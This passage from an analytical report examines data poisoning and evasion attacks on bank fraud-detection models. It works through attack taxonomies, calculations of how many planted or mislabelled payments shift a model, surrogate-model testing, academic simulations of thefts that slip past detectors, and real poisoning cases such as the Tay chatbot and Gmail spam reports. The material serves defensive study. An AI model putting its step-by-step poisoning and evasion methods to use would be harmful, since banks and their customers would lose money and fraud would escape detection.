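New labels can have the same bias. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2015) note in *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information* that the first labels to arrive come only from the few alerts that investigators have checked. Another week of these labels mostly gives the bank more examples of the kinds of transactions its current model already flags.

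Pooling data helps only if the banks miss different kinds of fraud. If ten banks all miss the same scam, their combined records contain ten times as many scam payments labelled "legitimate" as one bank's records. If one bank audits payments at random and finds the scam, its labels could help the other nine detect it, provided the scam looks similar in their data.

Older records can also add bias. Ostroukhov and colleagues limited Revolut's pretraining data to 25 months because older events can reflect products and habits that no longer exist. They didn't publish a test of other periods, so the best cut-off is unknown.

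Biased labels can also hide the benefit of better ones. Suppose a bank trains one model on its usual labels and another on carefully audited ones, and each model raises 100 alerts on the same test data.

| | Recorded frauds | Unreported frauds | Honest payments | Measured precision | True precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on the usual labels | 50 | 5 | 45 | 50% | 55% |
| Model trained on audited labels | 45 | 25 | 30 | 45% | 70% |

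The second model is much better, but on the bank's own records it looks worse, because the test counts the 25 unreported frauds as false alarms. To find out whether better labels improve detection, the bank would need to audit the test data as well.

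## How data poisoning works and where it has been recorded

Victims who don't report a scam spoil a bank's training data unintentionally, while someone who poisons it does so deliberately and can choose which records to spoil. Accidental errors often partly cancel out, but planted ones can all push the model in the same direction. Researchers have built many poisoning attacks in experiments. Far fewer have been recorded outside the laboratory, and the best-known of these hit chatbots, spam filters and malware scanners.

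### Aims, access and knowledge

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes a reference classification of attacks on machine learning. The 2025 edition, AI 100-2 E2025 (NIST, 2025), sorts attacks by the stage of learning at which they happen and by the attacker's aims, capabilities and knowledge.

An *availability attack* makes a model less accurate overall until nobody can rely on it. For example, an attacker's accomplices could dispute hundreds of ordinary purchases as card theft. The next model trained on those disputes would flag ordinary purchases, and the bank would have to raise its threshold to keep the number of alerts manageable.

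A *targeted attack* changes the model's decision on a few chosen cases, such as transfers to one particular account. A *subpopulation attack* does the same for a whole group, such as late-night transfers to new beneficiaries in one country. A *backdoor* makes the model misjudge any case that contains a planted pattern, such as a phrase in the payment reference. The attacker must put the pattern in the training data and later include it in the fraudulent payments.

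Fraudsters have good reason to prefer the narrower attacks. According to NIST, a bank can usually detect an availability attack from its normal performance figures, but targeted attacks are notoriously hard to defend against. A bank will also replace a model that fails everywhere, but may keep using it for months if it fails only on the fraudster's own payments.

Attackers also differ in what they can change. In their survey of attacks on financial AI, Zeng and colleagues distinguish between poisoning labels, features and whole records. The examples in this table are hypothetical.

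| What the attacker changes | Example at a bank | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | A fraud goes into the records as "confirmed genuine" | An employee, or a customer who lies when the bank calls |
| Features | Someone alters the device or location stored with past payments | Someone with access to the data or the software that supplies them |
| Added records | Hundreds of harmless payments pass between accounts the fraudster controls | Anyone who can open or take over accounts |

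NIST uses the term *clean-label poisoning* for attacks in which the attacker supplies the records but someone else labels them. This normally makes the attack harder, but it matters less with payments, because a fraudster who sends money between their own accounts can be fairly sure the bank will label the transfers as legitimate.

Finally, attackers differ in how much they know. A *white-box* attacker knows everything, including the training data and the type of model. A *black-box* attacker knows almost nothing but may be able to submit cases and see the decisions. Most realistic attackers fall in between, and NIST calls these *gray-box*. For instance, an attacker might know roughly which features banks compute but not know the model. Such an attacker can train a *surrogate model* on similar data, work out an attack against it, and hope it also works on the real model.

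Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) note in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a review of more than 100 papers on poisoning, that some attacks work only if the attacker knows in advance exactly which cases they want the model to get wrong. This is hard to know when attacking a photo classifier, for example, which will receive other people's pictures, but much easier in fraud, because fraudsters choose their own future payments.

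### The attacker's two-level problem

The attacker has to choose the planted records before the bank trains its model, and the bank's training then decides how much harm they do. Researchers write this as one optimisation problem inside another. Let D be the bank's clean training data and P the records that the attacker adds. The model's adjustable numbers are θ, and the training loss L measures how badly the model fits its training data. H measures the harm on a set of cases V that the attacker cares about. The attacker then solves

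maximise H(V, θ*) by choosing P,

where θ* is the θ that minimises L(D ∪ P, θ).

The second line is the bank's ordinary training, which finds the model that best fits all the records, clean and planted. The first line is the attacker's choice of which records to plant, given the model that the bank would train on each possible set. In an availability attack, V is a broad sample of payments. In a targeted attack, V contains only the payments that the fraudster plans to make, and H is greatest when the model rates them as safe. The attacker also faces limits, such as a maximum number of planted records or a ban on values that would look absurd.

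Data poisoning can work even when the bank trains its model correctly. A better fit to the poisoned data can help the attacker.

Finding the best set of records to plant is hard because each candidate set produces a different trained model. An attacker could retrain a model for every candidate set, which is slow, or estimate how a small change in one record would shift the trained model and improve the records step by step. The second method suits models whose output changes smoothly, such as neural networks. A decision tree's output changes in jumps, so an attacker would more likely test records on a surrogate model. Either way, the attacker needs a good idea of the bank's features and data.

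### A few hundred records among ten million

Both levels are easy to solve by hand for a very simple model. Suppose a bank divides its payments into groups and the model stores one number for each group. Each payment is labelled 1 for fraud or 0 for legitimate. If training minimises the squared differences between a group's number and its labels, the best number is the average label, which is the group's recorded fraud rate.

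For example, a table might contain 10 million payments, including a group of 1,000 in which 50 are frauds, a fraud rate of 5%. The model blocks any group with a rate above 3%. A fraudster who wants to use this kind of payment adds 700 records that the bank labels as legitimate. The rate falls to 50 / 1,700 = 2.94%, and the model stops blocking the group. The 700 records are 0.007% of the table.

In general, if a group has n records and a fraud rate of r, and the model blocks rates above t, the attacker needs at least

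n × (r/t − 1)

legitimate-looking records. In this example that is 667. The size of the whole table doesn't appear in the formula, so another 90 million payments of other kinds would give no protection at all. What matters is the attacker's share of the group, and there the 700 records are anything but tiny, since they make up 41% of the poisoned group. The same attack on a group of 100,000 payments would take nearly 67,000 records. NIST describes the same pattern in published subpopulation attacks, where the number of poisoned records needed is proportional to the size of the group.

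The attack takes much less work with access to the labels. An employee who changed 20 of the 50 fraud labels to "legitimate" would bring the rate down to 3%, which is no longer above the limit. Without that access, the attack would take 667 payments.

The attack would barely change the bank's overall figures. Before it, the model blocked all 1,000 payments in such a group, 950 of them honest. If the next 10 million payments contain a similar group, the poisoned model misses 50 more frauds but raises 950 fewer false alarms, so its accuracy improves. At the fraud share of European card payments, 10 million payments contain about 1,500 frauds, so recall falls by 3.3 percentage points. A bank could easily attribute that drop to normal variation or a new fraud method.

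An attack with 700 planted records doesn't last. The group's fraud rate is so close to the limit that two more reported frauds would raise it to 52 / 1,702 = 3.06%, and the next model would block the group again. The fraudster therefore has to steal the money before the labels arrive, plant many more records, or choose a scam that victims tend not to report.

Real models are harder to manipulate than this one. A boosted-tree model has no fixed groups, because its hundreds of trees may divide the data in different ways, so the planted payments would have to resemble the planned frauds in most of the features those trees use. The example still shows why the poisoned percentage of the whole table is a poor measure of an attack's danger. NIST also mentions a proof that defences against subpopulation attacks have fundamental limits. A plausible reason is that a bank that sees 700 harmless payments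 of a new kind can't tell from the table alone whether they came from a fraudster or from 700 honest new customers.

### Kearns and Li's worst-case limit

Michael Kearns and Ming Li asked in 1988 how much malicious data any learning method could withstand. They proved that, for almost any family of rules a model might have to learn, no method can guarantee an error rate below ε once the malicious share of the training data reaches ε/(1 + ε). (NIST mentions their work in its history of evasion, but this result concerns training data.)

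The reason fits in a short example. Imagine two possible rules that agree on every payment except those of one type, which makes up a share ε of all traffic. Under rule A these payments are frauds, and under rule B they are legitimate. Rule A is true. If a share β of the training data is malicious, the genuine records of this type make up (1 − β)ε of the data, all labelled as fraud. The attacker spends the whole share β on records of the same type labelled as legitimate. The two sides balance when

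β = (1 − β)ε, which gives β = ε/(1 + ε).

At that point the data look exactly as they would if rule B were true and the attacker had lied in the other direction. No algorithm can tell the two situations apart, and one that picks the wrong rule gets the whole share ε wrong. Collecting more data doesn't help as long as the malicious share stays the same.

A bank could guarantee an error rate below 1% only if less than 0.99% of its data were malicious. But only 0.015% of card payments are fraudulent, so a model that never flags anything already has an error rate of 0.015%. To guarantee a lower rate than that in the worst case, the bank would have to keep malicious records below about 0.015% of its data, or 1,500 in 10 million.

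The 700 records in the earlier example are less than half of that. The attack worked because the attacker only had to change the model's decision on one group, not raise its overall error, and because honest payments already made up 95% of that group. A model can therefore stay well within Kearns and Li's limit and still fail on the group a fraudster targets.

The limit is also pessimistic because it assumes an attacker who knows the true rule and the bank's learning method and can insert any record with any label. A fraudster has much less power. The result rules out certain guarantees for the bank, but it doesn't predict what a real attacker will achieve.

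### From worm signatures to payment tables

NIST dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006. Its target was Polygraph, a program that learned to recognise computer worms from byte sequences shared by suspicious network traffic. Researchers sent it suspicious traffic that shared misleading sequences, and it learned useless signatures.

Two years later, another group attacked spam filters that learn from the words in each message. They wrote spam containing long lists of words from ordinary business mail. These messages were correctly labeled as spam, but learning from them led the filter to associate the ordinary words with spam and block legitimate mail. The attack disrupted mail without breaching the system, but people who keep losing real mail may well switch the filter off.

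In 2012, Battista Biggio and colleagues introduced the two-level formulation to the field in work on *support vector machines*, which separate two classes with the widest possible gap. They calculated which records would do harm instead of guessing. Others attacked *anomaly detectors*, which learn what is normal and flag whatever lies too far from it. If the detector keeps updating its average, an attacker can add points just inside the boundary, and each one moves the average a little closer to the behaviour the attacker wants to hide.

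Later attacks targeted tables of health and business data, but Cinà and colleagues found that the vast majority of the research concerns image classifiers. Research on images is a poor guide to attacks on payment data, because an attacker can change thousands of pixels slightly without anyone noticing, while a payment has a few dozen fields, many of which the bank computes itself.

### Label-flipping experiments

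The simplest poisoning attack, *label flipping*, changes the labels on some records and leaves the rest of the data unchanged. Kure, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) tested it on insurance claims in *Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models*. When they flipped 5% of the fraud and non-fraud labels in the training data, a random forest's recall fell from 88% to 47%.

There are several reasons to doubt this alarming result. When Kure and colleagues introduce the data, they describe them as anonymised insurance claims but do not give their source or number. More seriously, according to their description of the workflow, they poisoned the data before splitting them into training and test sets. If so, about 5% of the test labels were also wrong, and a model could appear much worse even if it had not changed.

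In a hypothetical test, 8% of 10,000 claims are fraudulent, and a model flags 88% of the real frauds and no honest claims. Only the test labels change.

| | Correct test labels | 5% of test labels flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Claims labelled as fraud | 800 | 1,220 |
| Of these, flagged by the model | 704 | 669 |
| Measured recall | 88% | 55% |

Label flipping marks 460 honest claims as fraud. The model flags none of them, so they count as missed frauds. This accounts for 33 of the 41 points by which recall fell in the experiment.

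Even this explanation doesn't fit all of the published results. Calculated from the scores, the share of frauds among the test claims was about 8% before the attack and about 20% after it. Flipping 5% of the labels should have raised the share only to about 12%. Kure and colleagues also report that accuracy fell by 22%, although wrong test labels alone could have lowered it by at most about five points. The two sets of scores probably come from different test data, so the drop in recall isn't a usable estimate of poisoning's effect on a fraud model.

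*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) gives another reason for doubt. It reports tests in which researchers flipped between 5% and 20% of the labels in two standard image datasets, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing. The table shows the accuracy lost on clean test data.

| Model | Data | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | Digits, any flipping rate | At most 0.75 points |
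| Random forest | Clothing, any flipping rate | At most 0.70 points |
| Logistic regression | Digits, 20% flipped | 7.05 points |
| Linear support vector machine | Clothing, 10% flipped | 6.60 points |

The random forest's performance barely dropped, even with four times as many wrong labels as in the insurance experiment. This makes sense when the errors are scattered, because each tree bases its answer on many examples, and four correct labels outweigh one wrong label. The support vector machine did worse on clothing with 10% of the labels flipped than with 20%, so chance may account for some of the differences.

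But the image results don't carry over directly to payments either, because the image classes are about the same size, while fraud is rare. Suppose a bank has a million payments, 150 of them fraudulent, and someone flips 5% of all labels at random. Seven or eight frauds would be relabeled as legitimate, and about 50,000 legitimate payments would be labeled as fraud. More than 99% of the fraud labels would be wrong. The bank would notice, because its recorded fraud rate would jump from 0.015% to about 5%.

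A fraudster would flip labels only from fraud to legitimate. Flipping all 150 fraud labels would change just 0.015% of the records but leave the model with no frauds to learn from. A flipping rate therefore means little unless the researchers also state which labels they flipped. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) gives an example from spam filters, where relabelling a small share of spam as legitimate considerably damaged detection.

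*Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) tested an attack on a model that identifies vehicles by sound. Relabelling 48 trucks as cars, 0.5% of the training data, made the model classify 95.7% of trucks as cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Trucks were only about 3% of the data, so the 48 changed labels covered roughly a sixth of them.

The unchanged accuracy is a little odd. If the clean model had recognised trucks well, failing to recognise nearly all of them should have lowered accuracy by almost three percentage points. The clean model may already have confused many trucks with another vehicle, in which case the attack did less damage than the 95.7% suggests.

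The general point still holds because it is arithmetic. If a class makes up a share s of the cases, a model that misses every case in that class loses at most s in accuracy. For trucks that is three percentage points. For fraudulent card payments it is 0.015 points, which is too little to notice. Recall for the class would reveal the loss, unless the attacker's false labels have also entered the test set.

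### Attacks recorded outside the laboratory

NIST considers poisoning difficult to carry out in the real world, because the attacker needs some control over the training process. It lists three documented cases, none involving a fraud model.

The earliest of these cases is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and withdrew within a day. According to MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, users coordinated to feed it racist language, partly through a command that made it repeat whatever they wrote. Tay then used similar language with other people unprompted. The attackers needed no technical skill, and they wanted to embarrass Microsoft rather than get anything past a filter.

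The Gmail case is much closer to fraud. Gmail users can mark a message as "not spam", and Google uses these reports to train its filter. Bursztein (2018), who worked on anti-abuse at Google, wrote in *Attacks against machine learning* that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge amounts of spam as "not spam". He counted at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

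This is one-way label flipping by people with a financial motive. Bursztein doesn't claim that any attempt shifted the filter. NIST instead says that attackers sent millions of emails to poison the filter, at about the same time as the attack on Tay, so that other malicious messages could get through. Bursztein's account deserves more weight because he had first-hand knowledge, and it supports only the claim that spammers tried to poison the filter.

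A bank collects similar feedback when it asks customers to confirm suspicious payments, and a fraudster who controls an account can confirm every one. But the same tactic would be far more expensive against a bank, because a bank account requires an identity check and a payment requires money, while an email account costs almost nothing.

Bursztein also describes the reverse tactic, in which people report honest content as abusive to harm a competitor or take revenge. Against a fraud model, attackers would dispute genuine purchases from a shop until the model starts to block the shop's customers.

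The third case concerns VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for many antivirus companies' scanners to check. Someone took a sample from a common ransomware family, used a tool called metame to produce altered copies, and uploaded them. Several companies then classified the copies as part of that family. MITRE ATLAS treats this as poisoning, because most of the copies wouldn't run and they entered the data that companies use to train their models.

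There is little evidence of harm. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities that credits McAfee's researchers with the finding, reports only that the copies would not always run. Neither record shows whether any scanner became worse at recognising working ransomware or misclassified harmless files as ransomware more often. The label may have been reasonable, since a broken copy of ransomware is still derived from ransomware. The records also do not establish what the uploader wanted.

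An experiment provides better evidence that this kind of attack is possible. Lan, Demetrio and colleagues added tiny malicious patterns to harmless Android apps, causing antivirus scanners to flag the apps as malware. Models trained on the scanners' verdicts would then learn from false labels that the attacker never edited directly. A fraudster could attempt something similar against a shared fraud database by giving honest activity one feature that triggers other companies' rules.

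Cinà and colleagues mention a few more incidents, including manipulated search suggestions and an extremist group that mislabelled pictures to produce antisemitic results in Google's image search. Like the cases NIST lists, these attacks relied on systems that took in data from the public. In NIST's three cases, the attackers also started after the system was released and relied on it continuing to learn. A fraud model that a bank retrains on its own payments is exposed to some of the same risk, but its attackers pay more for each record and wait longer for any effect.

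Attackers have targeted fraud controls more often through evasion than through poisoning. ID.me, a company that checks people's identities for US government agencies, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face-recognition step in the second half of 2020, according to NIST. People wore masks or used deepfakes and other people's pictures to claim unemployment benefits.

Real attackers also tend to use simple methods. NIST cites a study of 4,600 pages that a commercial phishing detector was unsure about. The researchers found 100 deliberate attempts to mislead the detector, and the attackers used tricks such as cropping or blurring images rather than optimisation. The spammers who attacked Gmail relied on volume. A real attack on a fraud model would therefore probably look more like a flood of cheap payments or false confirmations than a solution to the two-level problem.

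The lack of a confirmed case among these records is only weak evidence that fraud models are safe. Banks have little reason to publicise a successful attack, and they may not recognise one. A planted "legitimate" label looks the same in the table as the label on a scam that nobody reported, and a drop in recall of a few percentage points has many possible causes.

### The Azure fraud-detection story

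One web page, *Understanding Poisoning Attacks and Countermeasures for Machine Learning*, describes a successful attack on a live fraud model. Ganda writes that Microsoft discovered the attack, on an Azure fraud-detection system, in March 2024. Attackers had supposedly added 340,000 poisoned transactions over six months, cutting the system's accuracy from 94% to 67% and letting through $12 million in fraud.

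Ashish Ganda, who runs a technology consultancy in Sydney, doesn't claim first-hand knowledge of the attack. His source list includes an item from the "Microsoft Security Blog" without a link, and a web search for the details of the attack finds no other account.

The story is also implausible in itself. Fraud is so rare among ordinary card payments that a system with 94% accuracy would already make far more errors than one that flagged nothing. At 67%, the system would misclassify 330,000 of every million payments. Nearly all of these would be legitimate payments flagged as fraud, and customers would have noticed within hours.

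The figures on the page also repeat suspiciously. The digits 340 appear in the 340,000 records, the average annual losses of $340 million and the monitoring system's 340 measurements. The page also uses 23 for the percentage of live systems affected by poisoning, the percentage rise in scores for fraudulent transactions and the number of compromised models that financial institutions found. This repetition doesn't prove that anyone invented the numbers, but it makes them hard to trust.

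Unless Microsoft or an affected customer confirms it, the story remains unverified and can't count as a recorded attack.

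## Poisoning a bank's model through its own retraining

A thief can poison a bank's training data without breaking into its database. If the bank doesn't notice a fraudulent payment, it records the payment as legitimate and trains its next model on it. The thief also keeps the money, whereas planting harmless payments earns nothing by itself.

An accepted theft can do harm immediately by entering the customer's history and shifting the aggregated features of that customer's next payments. It can do further harm when the bank retrains its model, because the theft enters the training set with the wrong label and can change the scores of every customer's payments.

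### How accepted thefts change a customer's history

Suppose a bank blocks any payment more than three standard deviations above the customer's mean payment. A customer has made twenty payments with a mean of €100 and a standard deviation of €20, so the limit is €160. A thief with access to the account sends three payments, and the bank recalculates the limit after each one.

| Payment | Limit before | Mean afterwards | Standard deviation afterwards | Limit afterwards |
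|---|---|---|---|---|
| €155 | €160 | €102.62 | €22.76 | about €171 |
| €170 | €171 | €105.68 | €26.30 | about €185 |
| €184 | €185 | €109.09 | €30.28 | about €200 |

At the start, the bank would have blocked both the €170 and the €184 payment. The mean rises by only €9, but the standard deviation grows by half, because each unusual payment widens the range that counts as usual. If the customer has n payments with a standard deviation of s, and the thief sends one that lies k standard deviations above the mean, the new standard deviation is

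s × √( n/(n + 1) × (1 + k²/(n + 1)) ).

The effect is much weaker for customers with a long payment history. A single payment of €160 raises the limit by about €13 for a customer with 20 past payments, but by only about €1.50 for one with 200. Many customers have short histories. In the Italian bank data that Carminati and colleagues used, the median history was 11 transfers, even among customers who made more than five transfers a month.

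Legitimate payments lower the limit only slowly. If the customer makes five more payments of €100 after the thefts, it falls from €200 to about €190. With a 30-day window, each theft stops affecting the limit after 30 days, but any new thefts made by then will still count.

A machine-learning model relies on similar figures, though it has no single limit like this. Paladini and colleagues tested detectors that shared 20 inputs, 12 of which summarised the customer's recent payments to the same beneficiary. The payment histories left out known frauds but included frauds the bank had accepted. Once a bank accepts a fraudulent payment, the thief's account also stops being a new beneficiary for that customer.

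The model stays the same and only its inputs change, so a bank that never retrained it would still be exposed.

### From the customer's history to the next model

At the next retraining, the three thefts become three rows labelled legitimate. Three rows among half a million will usually make no difference, unless few honest customers make similar payments.

Many banks also give recent records more weight so the model keeps up with changing habits. Paladini and colleagues used weights that shrink steadily with age. Their target data covered about four months, so the newest payments counted roughly twice as much as the oldest. In the earlier example, a fraudster needed 667 harmless-looking payments to get a group of 1,000 records below the blocking threshold. If each old record had half the weight of a new one, about 334 would be enough.

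The two routes also overlap. When the customer pays €100 after the thefts, the training row for that honest payment records it as €9 below the mean, although the customer used to pay exactly that amount. If the customer later reports the thefts, the bank has to correct three labels and recompute the history and every training row that drew on it. Otherwise the limit stays at about €200 even though the bank knows about the fraud.

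### The experiments on Italian bank data

Paladini and colleagues at the Politecnico di Milano simulated this attack on transfers from an Italian bank. The target data covered October 2014 to February 2015 and contained 470,950 legitimate transfers by about 58,500 customers. The bank supplied at most 627 real frauds, so the researchers added about 4,200 synthetic ones to bring the share of fraud to 1%. In some of the synthetic frauds, a thief logs in from another device with stolen details, while in others, malware on the customer's own device redirects a genuine transfer.

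They attacked six detectors: logistic regression, a support vector machine, a neural network, a random forest, boosted trees, and a system they call active learning. The last combines the random forest with an autoencoder, a neural network that detects unusual payments.

In each simulation, a thief targeted 30 customers over two months. Malware on the victims' devices let the thief see their payments and send transfers in their names. The thief created candidate transfers that imitated each victim's habits and tested them on a surrogate model to choose which to send. If the bank's detector flagged a theft, the bank froze the account and the attack on that customer ended. Otherwise, the thief waited for the bank to retrain the detector and then tried to take more.

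The researchers varied what the thief knew. With no knowledge of the detector, the thief had only some of the victims' past payments and an older set of bank transfers. With partial knowledge, the thief also knew which features the detector used and how often the bank retrained it. With full knowledge, the thief had an exact copy of the detector, which Paladini and colleagues consider hardly achievable in practice. They also tried three strategies, from cautious to greedy, and averaged the results of three runs for each combination of knowledge and strategy.

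With no or partial knowledge, the thief took between €41,995 and €388,342, depending on the detector and the strategy. Between 49% and 83% of the submitted thefts got through, and the detectors eventually caught the thief on 53% to 91% of the victims' accounts. With full knowledge, the thief took up to €1,029,231. The table averages the three strategies for a bank that retrains every two weeks.

| Detector | False positive rate on ordinary payments | Stolen with no knowledge | Stolen with partial knowledge | Stolen with full knowledge |
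|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active learning | 9.4% | €53,000 | €57,000 | €274,000 |
| Random forest | 7.3% | €55,000 | €81,000 | €294,000 |
| Boosted trees | 5.0% | €187,000 | €158,000 | €424,000 |
| Logistic regression | 4.9% | €256,000 | €316,000 | €673,000 |
| Neural network | 4.6% | €267,000 | €276,000 | €502,000 |
| Support vector machine | 4.4% | €291,000 | €251,000 | €920,000 |

Paladini and colleagues conclude that simpler models such as logistic regression and the support vector machine are easier to exploit. But when the thief knows nothing about the detector, detectors with higher false positive rates lose less, without exception. The random forest may have done well partly because it flagged so many honest payments. Boosted trees lost clearly less than logistic regression at nearly the same false positive rate, so the algorithm probably matters too.

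Ventura's master's thesis from the same university, *Improving Poisoning Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, supports this reading. Ventura attacked eight detectors with 15 victims per run and got nearly the opposite ranking. When the thief had no knowledge of the detector, the support vector machine mostly lost the least and the random forest was among those that lost the most. In this study the support vector machine had a false positive rate of 17.7%, against 1.5% for the random forest, and Ventura attributes its resistance to its many false alarms. The neural network doesn't fit this pattern, because it flagged almost no honest payments and still lost less than the random forest.

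A real bank would have to raise the threshold to cut these false alarms, and more of the thefts would then get through.

### What a surrogate model gives the thief

The attack depends on the surrogate because a thief gets few chances to test payments on the real detector. One flagged transfer is enough to lose the account. The thief can test candidate payments on the surrogate without alerting the bank. When the thief had no or partial knowledge, the surrogate rejected roughly nine candidates in ten, and most of those it passed also got past the bank's detector.

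A surrogate works even if it uses a different algorithm from the bank's model. Models trained on similar payments tend to learn similar signs of fraud, so a payment that one classifies as legitimate will often pass the other too. Researchers call this *transferability*. Paladini and colleagues used boosted trees as the surrogate in every test with limited knowledge, and its choices transferred to all six detectors.

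Partial knowledge added little to the average theft, which across the six detectors was about €185,000 with no knowledge, €190,000 with partial knowledge and €515,000 with full knowledge. In their earlier work on evasion, Carminati and colleagues also found that extra knowledge made no significant difference until the thief knew everything, even when a simulated thief had the bank's training data but not its model. On these results, a bank gains little from keeping its list of features secret and much more from protecting the model itself.

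But the thief with "no knowledge" still had considerable advantages. Paladini and colleagues trained the surrogate on the same bank's transfers from 2012 and 2013 and assumed that the thief would compute aggregated features the same way the bank did. They acknowledge that real bank data are hard to obtain and that they didn't test a surrogate trained on another bank's data. A thief with data from another country, or with only simulated payments, might do much worse.

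The thief with full knowledge was never caught, because the surrogate was an exact copy of the detector and the thief could discard every payment that the bank would have flagged. The share of candidate payments that the copy passed is more informative. It was 2% to 3% for the random forest and 18% to 29% for the support vector machine, so the support vector machine had far larger blind spots, at least for payments of this kind.

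### Did the retraining matter?

All these thefts are evasion, since each payment had to get past the detector when the thief sent it. They are also successful poisoning if the false labels made later thefts easier. Researchers could test this by repeating the attack on a model that they never retrain, or that they retrain without the stolen payments. If the thief then took much less, the false labels would explain the difference. The thefts could also make later ones easier by changing the customers' histories, and researchers could measure that effect separately by leaving the thefts out of those histories.

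Paladini and colleagues didn't run either comparison. They retrained every detector in every experiment, so their totals combine the effects of evasion, contaminated histories and contaminated training data. Ventura doesn't report a run without retraining either.

The stolen sums grew by roughly 20% to 130% a week in the runs with limited knowledge. But the thief was trying for more in each round, so the sums could have grown even if the model had never changed. The history route could also produce this growth, as in the example with the rising limit.

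Indirect evidence suggests that retraining contributed less than the name "poisoning attack" implies. In 34 of the 36 combinations with no or partial knowledge, the median time to detection was under 14 days. The bank retrained every two weeks, so in those 34 it caught at least half of the detected thefts before the model had learned from any stolen payment. The defence that Paladini and colleagues designed also worked mainly by stopping first attempts.

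Greedy strategies usually stole more than cautious ones. If the gains came mostly from gradually shifting the model, cautious strategies should have stolen more, although a greedy thief also takes more with each successful payment.

The earlier attack by Carminati and colleagues got 60% to 100% of its frauds past the detectors, even though the thief in that threat model couldn't influence the training data. The studies used different features and detectors, so their rates aren't strictly comparable, but evasion alone can clearly be very effective.

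Comparing retraining frequencies gives a rough test of whether false labels were driving the thefts, since a bank that retrained every week would absorb false labels faster than one that retrained every two weeks. Paladini and colleagues found no substantial difference overall between the two schedules. However, against the neural network, a thief with full knowledge took €728,843 to €913,697 with weekly retraining, nearly double the amount with retraining every two weeks.

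Even that exception has another possible explanation, because a thief who knows the schedule raises the sums after each retraining. A thief who starts with €100 and doubles the sum each round takes €25,500 in eight one-week rounds but only €1,500 in four two-week rounds, even if the model learns nothing from the thefts.

Ventura's results partly separate the bank's retraining schedule from the surrogate's. When the thief knew how often the bank retrained, the surrogate followed the same schedule. When the thief had no knowledge, the surrogate retrained weekly regardless of the bank's schedule. The table gives the average theft across the eight detectors, calculated from the results for transfers within Italy and the more cautious version of the attack.

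| Thief's knowledge | Thief's schedule | Bank retrains weekly | Bank retrains every two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Same as the bank's | €8.5 million | €2.0 million |
| Partial | Same as the bank's | €1.7 million | €1.2 million |
| None | Weekly in both cases | €1.20 million | €1.23 million |

Weekly retraining coincided with larger thefts when the thief's schedule changed along with the bank's, but the difference almost disappeared when only the bank's schedule changed. The same happened in the greedier version, with averages of €2.09 million and €2.13 million. This suggests that most of the gap came from the thief's pace rather than from how quickly the bank's model absorbed false labels.

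The evidence is still weak, because the figures average only two runs and individual detectors moved in both directions. Frequent retraining also gives the bank newer examples of correctly labelled fraud, which could cancel out the harm from the false ones. A bank that retrains every two weeks still takes in the poisoned records, but it does so later.

The number of false records is also inconclusive. Based on the shares that Paladini and colleagues report, an average run left between 55 and 200 accepted thefts in a dataset of about 476,000 transfers, or at most 0.04%. The dataset also held more than 4,800 correctly labelled frauds, but nearly nine-tenths of those were synthetic. The bank had only about 600 real frauds on record, so 200 false examples would be a large number by comparison, and they might have had more influence on a model trained without the synthetic frauds.

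### How realistic the attack is

The simulations by Paladini and colleagues assume that customers never report thefts. Only the detector can expose the thief, and a victim gets protection only after the detector flags a payment. Paladini and colleagues justify this by noting that bank staff usually review only flagged transactions, but customers also look at their accounts.

If a victim reported the theft before the next retraining, the bank would instead store it as fraud, and it would become a useful training example. If each of 30 victims had a 5% chance per day of noticing and reporting the thefts, about 15 would still be unaware after two weeks, and fewer than two after eight weeks. Reports can be slow, as the delays in blocking stolen cards show, but most cards in that study were blocked within ten days, before a retraining at two weeks would have taken place.

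The amounts stolen make it even less plausible that victims would stay silent. When the thief had no or partial knowledge, the average loss was between €1,400 and €12,900 per victim over two months. The highest total with full knowledge was about €34,000 per victim. In Ventura's most extreme result, the thief took €45.5 million from 15 people in eight weeks, or about €3 million each. Few customers have that much in an account, and almost all of them would notice it was gone.

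Some thefts could stay hidden for longer because not every customer checks their statements. Ventura also mentions malware that changes what a web page displays, which could in principle hide a transfer from a customer who checks their account only on the infected computer. A call from the bank, a paper statement or a declined card would still reveal it. The assumption that thefts go unnoticed is most plausible for small thefts from people who rarely check their accounts, and those bring in the least money.

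The thief also needs an account to receive the money. Ventura tested transfers within Italy separately from transfers abroad, and the detectors treated the foreign ones as more suspicious. Against the random forest, a cautious thief with no knowledge took €1.66 million through domestic transfers but only €51,000 through foreign ones. The support vector machine and logistic regression blocked every foreign theft in the same test. Stealing large sums would therefore require domestic accounts, which banks and police can trace and freeze. One victim's report could expose a receiving account and the thefts from other customers that went through it.

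The bank's own records suggest that real thieves behaved differently. According to Ventura, the 606 reported frauds from 2014 and 2015 averaged €21,320, about twelve times the average transfer, so these thieves weren't generally imitating their victims' habits. But the records include only discovered frauds. A thief who took small, ordinary-looking amounts would be much less likely to appear in them, so they can't show how common such thefts were.

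Lunghi and colleagues' objection about the volume of data in a production system applies to poisoning through retraining, but not to poisoning through customers' histories. Even if a bank processes a billion payments a year, three thefts are enough to change what looks normal for a customer who makes only twenty.

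## Poisoning through suppliers, shared training and insiders

The thieves in the Italian simulations could influence the bank's model only by sending payments. Other people can get closer to the training process. A bank may buy data or a ready-made model, train a model jointly with other banks, or accept cases from brokers. Its own staff also handle the labels.

| Attacker | Access needed | What the attacker changes | What the bank could notice |
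|---|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | The records before delivery | Labels, features or whole records | A different fraud rate or mix of cases in the new batch |
| Model supplier | The training process or the finished model | The model itself | Extra components, or decisions that differ from a trusted version's |
| Member of a joint training scheme | A place in the scheme | The updates it sends | An unusually large update, or a worse shared model |
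| Broker or branch | The right to submit claims or applications | Added records | Clusters of nearly identical cases |
| Employee | Permission to edit labels, rules or training code | Labels, rules or the model | Entries in the edit log, or customers who contradict a verdict |

Most of these attackers could plant a backdoor, which leaves the model's ordinary results almost unchanged until someone uses the trigger.

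### Backdoors in payment histories

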